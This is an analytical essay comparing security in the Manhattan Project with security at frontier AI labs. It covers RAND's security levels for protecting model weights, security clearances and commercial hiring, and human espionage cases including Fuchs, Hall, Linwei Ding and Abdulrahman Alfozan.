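# Security in state weapons programs and in private AI labs

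## What is being compared, and what exposure means

A weapons program is a state-run effort to develop a weapon in secret, including the private contractors and universities that work for it. A frontier lab is a private company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Both hold technical knowledge that foreign governments want. States have guarded weapons secrets for far longer than companies have guarded AI models, so several writers on AI policy use the record of weapons programs to argue what the labs should expect. The strength of that argument depends on how similar the two kinds of organisation are. The security record of weapons programs is also worse than its reputation, since Soviet spies penetrated the best-known program, the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War.

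### The two kinds of organisation

The Manhattan Project is the standard case of a weapons program. The United States led it, with Britain and Canada as partners, and Major General Leslie Groves of the US Army Corps of Engineers directed it from 1942 to 1946 (Wikipedia, *Manhattan Project*). Its purpose was to build the first nuclear weapons, and the state that paid for them was the only customer, but private contractors employed most of the workers. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), which draws on a once-secret postwar personnel report, shows that the project grew from almost no employees in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in mid-1944. By the end of 1946 it had hired about 610,000 people, and more than 560,000 had left. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bomb, never had more than a couple of thousand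 of these employees. It also received 4 percent of the $1.89 billion spent through 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. About 84 percent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium.

Among the frontier labs, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the easiest to describe, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its finances. (It is still "private" in the sense that no state owns it.) According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company's seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes, a trust elects four of the seven directors, and Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion.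 Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue per employee over the last twelve months as $6.6 million, which implies a staff of a little over 5,000, though this headcount is calculated rather than published and could be off by some hundreds.

Anthropic sells access to its models. In the year to 30 September 2026, more than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each and about 250 paid $10 million or more, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*. The company buys and rents its computing from other firms, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet. It has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, more than double the cost of the Manhattan Project in 2023 dollars.

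By headcount, a lab of this sort resembles Los Alamos rather than the whole Manhattan Project. The data centres are the counterpart of Oak Ridge and Hanford, and outside companies supply most of Anthropic's. Google DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to Alphabet, which builds its own. Labs of both kinds mostly follow their own rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, and found that most risk management was still voluntary.

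### What a thief would want

A weapons program has designs, materials and plant know-how. A spy can carry a design out on paper or in memory, but somebody must physically remove enriched uranium or plutonium. Plant know-how is harder to take than a design and easier to take than the materials, and it can be worth more than it seems. Oak Ridge had three plants that each enriched uranium by a different method. The two largest cost about $500 million each, so a rival who learned which method worked best could avoid paying for the others.

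Still, a country that steals a bomb design has to build the bomb. The Soviet Union worked from stolen American secrets, yet by the estimates Wellerstein cites, its bomb took about 600,000 people, roughly as many as the American one. The theft may have saved time and prevented some mistakes, but the Soviet Union had to build its own plants.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, explained why this makes weights the obvious target in a study of how labs could protect them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to produce some 750 words with a finished model. The figures are out of date, but the file is worth stealing because making a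 model costs so much more than running one. Stealing weights is more like stealing plutonium than stealing a weapon design, because the thief gets the finished product. However, the owner of the plutonium would notice it was gone, while copying a file leaves the original in place.

The model file runs to terabytes, which makes moving it easier to detect, and it loses value over time. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a later RAND study, that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who fails to steal last year's model could train its equal with about a third of the computing.

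The study itself is about the labs' algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and know-how for training a model, which are held in code, documents and people's heads. Stolen weights give a thief one model, while a better training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, though only if the thief also has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Some of these secrets keep their value for weeks and others for years. Some are also very small. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In this respect, algorithmic secrets resemble a bomb design much more than weights do.

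Labs also have business plans, which cover release dates, prices, contracts and the abilities of models not yet on sale. A listed company must publish much of what a weapons program would classify, so the comparison is uneven here. Anthropic's prospectus is nearly 440 pages long and lists the company's main suppliers of computing. Half a century or more earlier, a bomb project kept even the number of people on its payroll secret.

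### Exposure in three parts

Exposure means how likely a state attacker (an intelligence service or people working for one) is to obtain a given secret within a given time, and how much the loss would matter. It depends on how often the attacker tries, how often its attempts succeed, and what a success is worth to it.

The first two combine simply. If a state makes *n* separate attempts in a year and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 2 percent chance per attempt, ten attempts give about 18 percent and a hundred give about 87 percent. A defence that stops nearly every attack can therefore still fail against an opponent who keeps trying. Multiplying this chance by the worth of the secret gives a rough measure of exposure. It is rough partly because real attempts are not independent. An attack that the defender notices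 makes the next one harder, and a hundred attempts on one sound defence may all fail for the same reason. The measure also fits weights better than know-how, because one copy of a file is enough, whereas know-how leaks in pieces and each new source adds something.

Nobody has good figures for any of the three. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counting only the known cases therefore underestimates both attempts and successes, for weapons programs and labs alike. The three also affect one another, since a more valuable secret attracts more attempts.

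An institutional disanalogy is a difference in how two organisations are run that weakens an inference from one to the other. It therefore matters only if it changes the number of attempts, the rate of success or the value of a success, and anyone who appeals to it has to say whether it raises or lowers that quantity. A general ran the Manhattan Project and founders control Anthropic, but that difference alone changes none of the three. It starts to matter if, for instance, impatient investors lead a lab to spend less on guarding its models, because then more attempts succeed.

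A larger workforce gives spies more people to approach, but it adds exposure only if those people know something worth passing on. The Manhattan Project hired more than a hundred times as many people as Anthropic employs, but most of them built or operated plants. A single difference can also increase exposure in one way and reduce it in another. When a lab publishes a method, nobody has a reason to steal it, but publication also gives foreign recruiters a list of the people likely to invent the next one.

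### Attackers and security levels

The success rate depends heavily on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them, and pairs each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5) meant to withstand it.

| Class | An operation comparable to | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
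| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with little money but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | A hundred people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
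| OC5 | A thousand people, some of them years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities | SL5 |

The classes describe individual operations rather than the countries that run them. A state able to mount OC5 operations reserves them for very few targets, but the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. The budgets also make attacks look more expensive than they are, because a state that has already built its tools and networks can reuse them at little extra cost.

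SL3 is demanding by commercial standards. The lab keeps its weights in a few central places, and staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The lab watches for insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who take or pass on secrets, or whom somebody else uses to do so. It hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, and it maintains two independent layers of defence so that a single failure does not expose the weights. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add formal labels for sensitive documents, lists of who may know what, screening of new hires and a ban on personal devices for research. These measures are meant to stop criminals and insiders acting on their own account. By RAND's definitions, protection against an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence service requires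 SL4.

At SL5, weights not in production use stay on a network with no outside connection, in a place where nobody works unsupervised. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of defence, tight limits on hardware and software suppliers, and protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified information. When a system breaks, security takes priority over getting it running again. For the most valuable algorithmic secrets, SL5 adds government-cleared staff or an equivalent check, no remote work, travel restrictions and, possibly, living quarters on site. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Work on a draft standard has since begun.

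SL5 is defined more cautiously than the levels below it. Levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its own. The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed far less about the top of the scale than the bottom. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is a good common vocabulary, but it does not provide a measured rate of success.

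### Four claims about weapons programs

Cleared staff who live on a guarded site and need permission to travel could be a description of Los Alamos, so the top of the scale already assumes that weapons programs knew how to keep secrets. Admirers of those programs usually credit four conditions. Each is a claim about what the programs did in practice, and about its effect on one or more parts of exposure:

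- The staff were vetted. Before anyone saw classified information the government investigated them and granted a security clearance, so fewer spies got in and fewer attempts succeeded.
- The military was in control, and officers could put secrecy ahead of speed, cost and the wishes of the scientists. This too should lower the rate of success.
- Work went on at isolated sites, under compartmentation, which means giving each person only the information that his or her task needs. A spy would find it harder to get in, and one who did would come away with less, so a success was also worth less.
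- There were no customers. With no product on sale, a foreign state had nothing to buy, probe or imitate, and one whole class of attempts never arose.

Strict security has failed often enough that all four are worth checking. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear program among the heavily protected organisations that have suffered severe breaches.

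## Security clearance and ordinary hiring

AI labs hire much as other technology companies do, without the vetting that weapons programs rely on. How much this adds to their security risk depends on what investigators can learn about a person in advance and whether the program acts on it. The Manhattan Project chose not to act on such information about some of its most valuable scientists.

### What a clearance is

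A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. A background investigation gathers the facts for that decision, but any employer can run its own background check without involving the government. A confidentiality agreement is an employee's promise to keep information secret, which gives the employer grounds to sue after a disclosure. Access control consists of the locks, passwords and permissions that determine which rooms and files a person can reach.

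The government uses the security clearance process to try to judge whether a person is likely to betray secrets. Other measures leave this risk in place, because access control cannot stop someone whose job requires the secret, and a thief who plans to leave the country can ignore a confidentiality agreement. A clearance alone does not give access to any particular file, since compartmentation still applies to the people who hold one.

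### A nuclear clearance today

In the United States, the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, grants its own clearances. The higher one, Q, covers the most sensitive weapons data, and the lower one is L. An applicant fills in a long questionnaire about roughly the last ten years, with questions on addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drugs, arrests and some kinds of psychiatric treatment. Investigators, most of whom work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, compare the answers with official records. For a Q, they also interview the applicant and acquaintances such as neighbours and colleagues.

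Department officials then decide whether to grant a clearance, using thirteen guidelines that apply across the federal government. The guidelines include allegiance, foreign influence, money problems, alcohol and past carelessness with protected information. No single factor decides the case, so an applicant with an old bankruptcy or a foreign spouse may still be cleared. Rejected applicants can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The employer has no say in the decision, and this includes the contractor that runs Los Alamos.

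*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with more than twenty leaders in industry and government, compares security clearance with hiring at technology companies. A standard commercial check usually covers criminal records and past employment, but it cannot show whether someone is open to blackmail over debts or has troubling contacts with a foreign intelligence service. The government can also require fingerprints and sometimes a polygraph, and an applicant who lies to it can face penalties beyond losing the job.

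Vetting continues after the department grants the clearance. Holders must report foreign travel, close foreign contacts, arrests and serious money trouble. The government used to reinvestigate Q holders every five years and L holders every ten. It has been replacing that cycle with continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records. If something turns up, the department can suspend a holder's access first and hear their case afterwards.

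Some people with security clearances still spy. Aldrich Ames, an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until the FBI arrested him in 1994, and he passed two polygraph examinations in that time. The clearance process probably keeps out many unsuitable people, but nobody can count the would-be spies it deterred from applying.

### Vetting in the Manhattan Project

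The civilian committees that ran wartime uranium research before the Army took over already required clearances for all employees, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. The Army kept the requirement and had to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people. Most went through a routine check. Security officers investigated more thoroughly when this check turned up something worrying or too little information. The people they investigated further were typically scientists and technicians who had recently come from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control.

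The response to a bad report depended on how much the project needed the person. Scientists were scarce, so the project's leaders decided early on to weigh the risk a doubtful employee posed against what he or she could contribute. Groves later recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount" and that every security decision, including clearances, had to serve the completion of the bomb.

The policy was older than Groves's command. Early in 1942 the US Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the leading physicists in the fission work, because he had signed petitions that it thought too radical. Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime scientific research, overruled the Navy in a reply of 28 February, which Wellerstein describes in *Documents from Restricted Data*. Bush argued that the press and scientific journals had already speculated too much about fission for it to stay as secret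 as he wished. He thought it was perhaps better to have scientists who might be security risks inside the project, under an oath of secrecy and under observation, than outside it and free to talk. He added that if a bomb came within reach, the government might do well to bring in almost every physicist in the country who knew the subject. Compton went on to direct the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago.

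Bush was using clearance to contain people who already knew too much, which is nearly the reverse of its normal purpose. An AI lab can do something similar by hiring a researcher whom a rival might otherwise get, but it cannot put that researcher under government observation or stop them from leaving.

J. Robert Oppenheimer had worked on the atomic bomb project since late 1941 with only an interim clearance. During the 1930s he had given money to Communist-supported causes, though he never joined the party, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. Groves and the scientific leaders knew about this when Groves chose him to run Los Alamos in February 1943.

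Soon after Oppenheimer arrived in New Mexico that spring, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence chief on the West Coast, began to investigate Soviet espionage at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, where Oppenheimer had worked. Pash linked several of the suspects to Oppenheimer. On 29 June he reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves could replace Oppenheimer at once, train a deputy who could take over, or call him to Washington and warn him that the government knew about his past and would tolerate no leaks. Pash recommended the warning because he thought Oppenheimer cared too much about his reputation, and about the honour that success would bring, to put them at risk. He also proposed giving Oppenheimer two bodyguards, who would supposedly guard against Axis agents but would also watch him.

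Groves visited Los Alamos and on 15 July ordered that Oppenheimer receive his clearance. A few days later he repeated the order from Washington, telling his staff to issue the clearance without delay, whatever information they held about Oppenheimer, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". In 1947 Groves wrote to the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer, but that he had judged Oppenheimer a loyal American.

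There is no good evidence that either Compton or Oppenheimer spied, so Groves and Bush were probably right about both men. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing that covered much of the same history. The bomb was long finished by then, and the government's need for him had changed more than the facts of his case.

The wartime clearance was weakest against spies among the few people who knew a great deal, where it mattered most. A good part of the project's protection came from watching people after it had let them in, which is harder for a lab to copy than a background check.

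### Theodore Hall

The risk Groves took on Oppenheimer turned out well, but the same policy failed with at least one scientist at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall. Hall graduated from Harvard at eighteen and went to work on the bomb as the project's youngest physicist. In 1944, at nineteen, he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York. He passed on information about the bomb's design and about methods of separating uranium. According to notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took from Soviet archives, Hall did this because he did not want the Soviet Union to be open to blackmail at a peace conference by the only country with the bomb.

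Vetting could have revealed that Hall was a Communist who had organised workers as a student, since somebody asking questions at Harvard might well have heard about it. Investigators would have had little else to examine, because an eighteen-year-old has few debts, former employers or foreign contacts. His left-wing politics were also milder than what Groves already knew about Oppenheimer and had decided to overlook. Hall made his offer to the Soviets only after he had started work, so an investigator in 1943 could not have discovered it.

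Stricter rules would have caught more spies, but they would also have flagged far more honest people. If a share *b* of the staff are spies, and a check flags a share *s* of the spies and a share *f* of everybody else, the chance that a flagged person is a spy is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Suppose a lab of 5,000 people has five spies, and its check flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of honest people. These figures are invented, but one spy in a thousand is a higher share than the Soviet spies historians have identified in the Manhattan Project's workforce. The check flags four spies and about 250 honest people, so fewer than 2 percent of those it flags are spies, and it misses the fifth spy. An employer that turned away everyone flagged would lose about a twentieth of its staff, and in 1943 those turned away would have included Oppenheimer and Compton.

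A government can reduce false alarms by looking more closely at each flagged person, as the Army did in its second investigations. That takes investigators and time, and it works less well on somebody as young as Hall.

The government never prosecuted Hall. After the war, American codebreakers read Soviet cables that identified him as a spy, but he did not confess when investigators questioned him. The government could not use the cables in court without revealing that it was reading Soviet messages. Hall admitted what he had done only after the cables were published in 1995.

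### Hiring and leaving at the labs

The labs publish little about how they screen new staff. Gekker and colleagues think the checks most technology companies use are too weak for the threat. They cite, among other evidence, North Korean operatives who have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some of them worked through "laptop farms", places in the United States that hold company laptops for operatives to control from abroad. An employer that misses a false identity is unlikely to detect an infiltrator who uses their own name and has a clean record.

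American law also limits what a private employer can find out. Most private employers may not use a lie detector to screen applicants. An employer that buys a report from a background-check firm needs the applicant's written consent. Employers generally may not ask about health, including psychiatric treatment, until after a job offer. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, employers must also wait until after a conditional offer to ask about criminal convictions. They generally may not demand access to personal social media accounts, and they may not control their employees' political affiliations. A California lab that rejected a physicist for signing petitions, as the Navy rejected Compton, would risk a lawsuit. The rules protect honest applicants, but they leave a lab with less information than a clearance official has.

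Growth makes screening harder. The leading AI companies have quickly added thousands of employees, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint republished. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells tools for detecting insiders, told the newspaper that companies usually verify a new employee's identity and then trust what the person does. That approach misses cases in which the danger develops over time. Nahum has a commercial interest in this view, but the cases at Google and, if the allegations are true, OpenAI fit his description.

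Neither the growth nor the turnover is remarkable by the standard of the Manhattan Project, though, which hired nearly five people for every job it had at its peak. But most of those who left the Manhattan Project were plant workers, and there was no competing American bomb project for them to join. A researcher who leaves OpenAI can do similar work for a direct rival such as Anthropic or Google. California courts will not enforce a contract that forbids this, although the researcher still may not take documents or reveal trade secrets.

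AI companies suspect that some departing employees take confidential files with them. OpenAI and Apple have gone to court over claims that staff took such files to their new employer, and Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who left for OpenAI. None of these cases involves a foreign state, and much know-how moves legally in people's heads. But once several labs know a method, a foreign state can steal it from whichever lab protects it least.

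Companies try to make up for thin screening with training. OpenAI has told its staff that a friendly parent at a playground might be a spy. It asks them to wipe whiteboards in case cleaning staff are working for somebody else, and not to wear its logo outside the office. It warns them about agents who offer sex or romance, and employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Such training probably helps against outsiders who approach an unsuspecting employee, but it does little to stop an employee who makes the first approach, as Hall did.

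### Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account for about a year, starting in May 2022. In their 2025 indictment, prosecutors counted more than a thousand files. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

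Over the same period, a start-up in China offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document in which he wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, and that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office.

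In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme only in late 2023, after the copying had stopped.

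On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and a payment of more than $189,000. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected with him.

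Nothing in the public account of the case suggests that a thorough investigation in 2019 would have stopped Ding, who started copying three years after Google hired him. There was more for continuous vetting to find. Ding had an undisclosed role at a foreign company and traveled to China to meet investors, and his badge was used in California while he was abroad. Google could have noticed the badge use without any government's help.

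The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan is still open, and no court has convicted him. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in 2025 and worked there as an engineering lead. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, investigators believe it had been there since about 28 September. They say security footage shows Alfozan near the room, which he had no permission to enter, and later looking behind the television. They also say company security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

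The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him under a statute against intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. They did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, but they raised a possible foreign connection when they argued against bail. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors said in a filing that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. He had also bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers answered that he had an interview for US citizenship in November, had lived in the country for fifteen years and had been a permanent resident since 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. OpenAI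 said it had no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

By late November, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse then granted bail on a $1 million bond and said that "there is no spy story" at present, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the court has set his trial for 20 January.

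Whatever the outcome, vetting is relevant to this case in a different way than it is to Ding's. A clearance official would have asked about regular contact with a foreign royal family, and a clearance holder would have had to report it. An ordinary employer would have to write its own rule requiring such reports, and it could check the answers only by the means available to a private company.

### Motives and penalties

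Some writers expect more insider theft at AI labs than in weapons programs because lab employees could be recruited with money. They argue that the Manhattan Project's spies risked prison or death, which few people will do for money, so the Soviet Union had to find people who shared its ideology. An employee who steals from a private company risks dismissal, a lawsuit or a short sentence, so these writers expect that many more people would steal for money than would have spied out of belief.

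The law allows harsher punishment for leaking nuclear weapons data than for stealing trade secrets. A person who passes nuclear weapons data to a foreign country can get life in prison. According to the US Department of Justice, the maximum is fifteen years per count for economic espionage and ten for trade-secret theft. Ding was convicted of theft on seven counts and got less than one year in total. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee who passed data on critics of the Saudi government to Saudi officials, got 42 months. Another former Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him.

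Wartime penalties were much milder than the law allowed. In 1943 the Army identified Soviet sources at the Berkeley laboratory. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could into jobs without secrets, where officers could watch them. One employee dismissed from the Chicago laboratory in 1944 was a reserve officer, whom the Army posted to northern Canada. Security officers found highly classified papers in his luggage, took them and sent him to the Pacific. The severe punishments came after the war. A British court sent the physicist Klaus Fuchs to prison in 1950, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953, but Hall, who gave away more than most, went unpunished.

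A spy at Los Alamos in 1944 faced a terrible penalty but was unlikely to be caught. Project security knew nothing about the espionage there until the late summer of 1945. An engineer copying files today faces a mild penalty, but the chance of detection may well be higher because companies can log every file he or she opens. Nobody has measured either probability, and the usual argument compares only the penalties.

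Spies' motives also don't divide neatly into ideology and money. Soviet intelligence liked to pay even its committed agents, because a spy who had taken money found it harder to stop or to confess. Ames risked life in prison to spy for more than $2 million. Gekker and colleagues still list ideology, along with debt and foreign recruitment, among the things that can turn an employee, and patriotism can motivate a Chinese or Saudi engineer much as communism motivated Hall. Prosecutors in the Alfozan case said they did not know whether he meant to help his own business, a foreign government or both.

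A bigger change is that AI secrets have a private market. A physicist who carried a bomb design out of Los Alamos could only give it to a government. Ding planned to build a company on what he took, without a spy agency recruiting him, and later sought funding from the Chinese state. Such attempts, which weapons programs hardly faced, add to the labs' exposure, although a state gains less from a thief acting on his own than from an agent who takes what it asks for. The financial and foreign-contact questions in a modern clearance therefore suit the labs' problem better than the political questions that Navy and Army officers asked in the 1940s.

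### Proposals to clear lab staff

RAND's SL5 already provides for cleared staff, and Gekker and colleagues suggest two ways this might work. The national clearance system could be extended to researchers in sensitive jobs, or labs could borrow parts of the investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a formal clearance. Either way, they want several levels of vetting, each tied to particular systems and to the weights, with fresh checks at intervals and whenever a person gains access to something more sensitive.

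The second route seems more practical. It could cover the few hundred people who work closest to the weights or the best training methods without classifying the work itself. Classification would oblige a company to run its research under government rules. The second route still needs new law. Gekker and colleagues leave open which legal authority would let parts of the government's system apply to private employment, and how far agencies must protect the information companies hand over.

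A lab needs staff with formal clearance to see classified intelligence about who is trying to steal from it, so clearance is useful apart from any role in catching spies. Weapons programs routinely receive such warnings, while a lab's security team mostly has to work out the threat for itself.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked vetting tenth among security measures for cost-effectiveness. They left it out of their top ten for importance, which included confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights. Gekker and colleagues also warn that heavy personnel security can slow research and make a lab less attractive to talented people. Groves faced the same trade-off and chose talent, but he had the Army to watch the people he let in. A lab that adopts clearance will be tempted to do the same whenever a check turns up something awkward about a researcher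 it badly wants, and a rival will be ready to hire that person.

The United States normally clears only its own citizens, so a formal clearance requirement would also exclude the many foreign nationals who work at the leading labs, an effect its advocates may not intend. It would have kept out Ding and Alfozan, who were both permanent residents, without any investigation.

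## Foreign scientists in weapons programs and in AI labs

AI labs have an international workforce, and so did the Manhattan Project, which depended on foreign scientists from the start. A citizens-only rule would have kept out many of the physicists who worked out how to build an atomic bomb, along with the most damaging spy among them.

### Refugees and the British team

In August 1940, US Army intelligence reported on two physicists at Columbia University who were working towards a nuclear chain reaction. It described Enrico Fermi, an Italian who had left because of Mussolini's racial laws, as undoubtedly a Fascist, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian Jew who had fled Berlin, as very pro-German. It advised against employing either man on secret work. If the government had followed this advice, the American project would have lost two of its founders. In December 1942 Fermi, still an Italian citizen,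 ran the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago. Groves disliked Szilard so much that he drafted an order to intern him as an enemy alien, but the Secretary of War refused to sign it.

Britain's rules on foreigners kept Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee, and Rudolf Peierls, who was born in Berlin, away from radar, the most secret research of the day. That left both men free to think about uranium. In March 1940, at the University of Birmingham, they estimated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, whereas earlier estimates had run to tons. The figure was too low, but it led the British government to start a bomb project, whose findings helped speed up the American one.

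At Los Alamos, Hans Bethe, a German refugee, ran the theoretical division. In 1944 a group led by Emilio Segrè, an Italian, found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simplest type of bomb. The laboratory had to turn to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. George Kistiakowsky, born in Kyiv, directed the work on those explosives. Britain sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos from the end of 1943, several of them refugees. Frisch and Peierls each led a group there.

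The Manhattan Project already controlled foreigners' access by task. Groves let the British work on the bomb's design and on two of the methods of enriching uranium, but kept them out of Hanford, where the plutonium was made. These limits did little to hinder Klaus Fuchs, because the British could work on the two tasks he most wanted to report on.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student in 1932. The Nazis were hunting party activists, and in 1933 he fled to Britain. He took a doctorate in physics at Bristol and then worked in Edinburgh under Max Born, another refugee. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local police that Fuchs was a Communist. The police told MI5, the British security service, which gave the report little weight because it came from the Nazi government.

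Britain interned Fuchs in 1940 and sent him to a camp in Canada. Born and others pressed for his release, and he was back in Britain by early 1941. Peierls then asked for him to help with the bomb calculations in Birmingham. MI5 hesitated, partly because an informant among the German refugees had also described him as a Communist. Officials told Peierls to share with Fuchs only what he needed to know. Peierls replied that a theorist could not work that way, and the officials gave in. Fuchs started in May 1941. Later that year he told a leading German Communist in London that he had information for the Soviet Union, and Soviet intelligence recruited him. He became a British subject in 1942.

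When Klaus Fuchs went to New York with the British team in December 1943, the Americans did not investigate him themselves. Groves had asked for an assurance that Britain had vetted its people, and he accepted the one he received. In January 1944 an MI5 officer advised against telling the Americans about Fuchs's politics, reasoning that Fuchs would find it harder to meet Communists in the United States. Within weeks Fuchs was meeting Harry Gold, an American courier for Soviet intelligence.

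In New York, Fuchs worked on the theory of gaseous diffusion, the method used at the largest enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. From August 1944 he was in Bethe's division at Los Alamos, in the group that calculated how implosion would work. In June 1945 he gave Gold a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before its first test. He stayed at Los Alamos until 1946, then returned to Britain to run theoretical physics at Harwell, the atomic research centre, where he passed a new MI5 review.

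In 1949 American codebreakers read part of a 1944 Soviet cable that summarised a secret paper on the diffusion plant, and the FBI established that Fuchs had written the paper. Other cables mentioned that the source had a sister in the United States, as Fuchs did. By then the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design. MI5 could not use the cables in court, so it needed a confession. Its interrogator, William Skardon, questioned Fuchs from December 1949 and let him believe that he might keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs did so in January 1950, and a court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison. He served nine and then moved to East Germany.

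Fuchs's nationality would have misled anyone who relied on it. He spied for the Soviet Union, but he was a German who had become a subject of Britain, America's closest ally. The useful clue was his Communist Party membership. MI5 had reports of it from two sources years before he saw any American secrets, but discounted them each time because someone needed his work.

### Counting the labs' foreign staff

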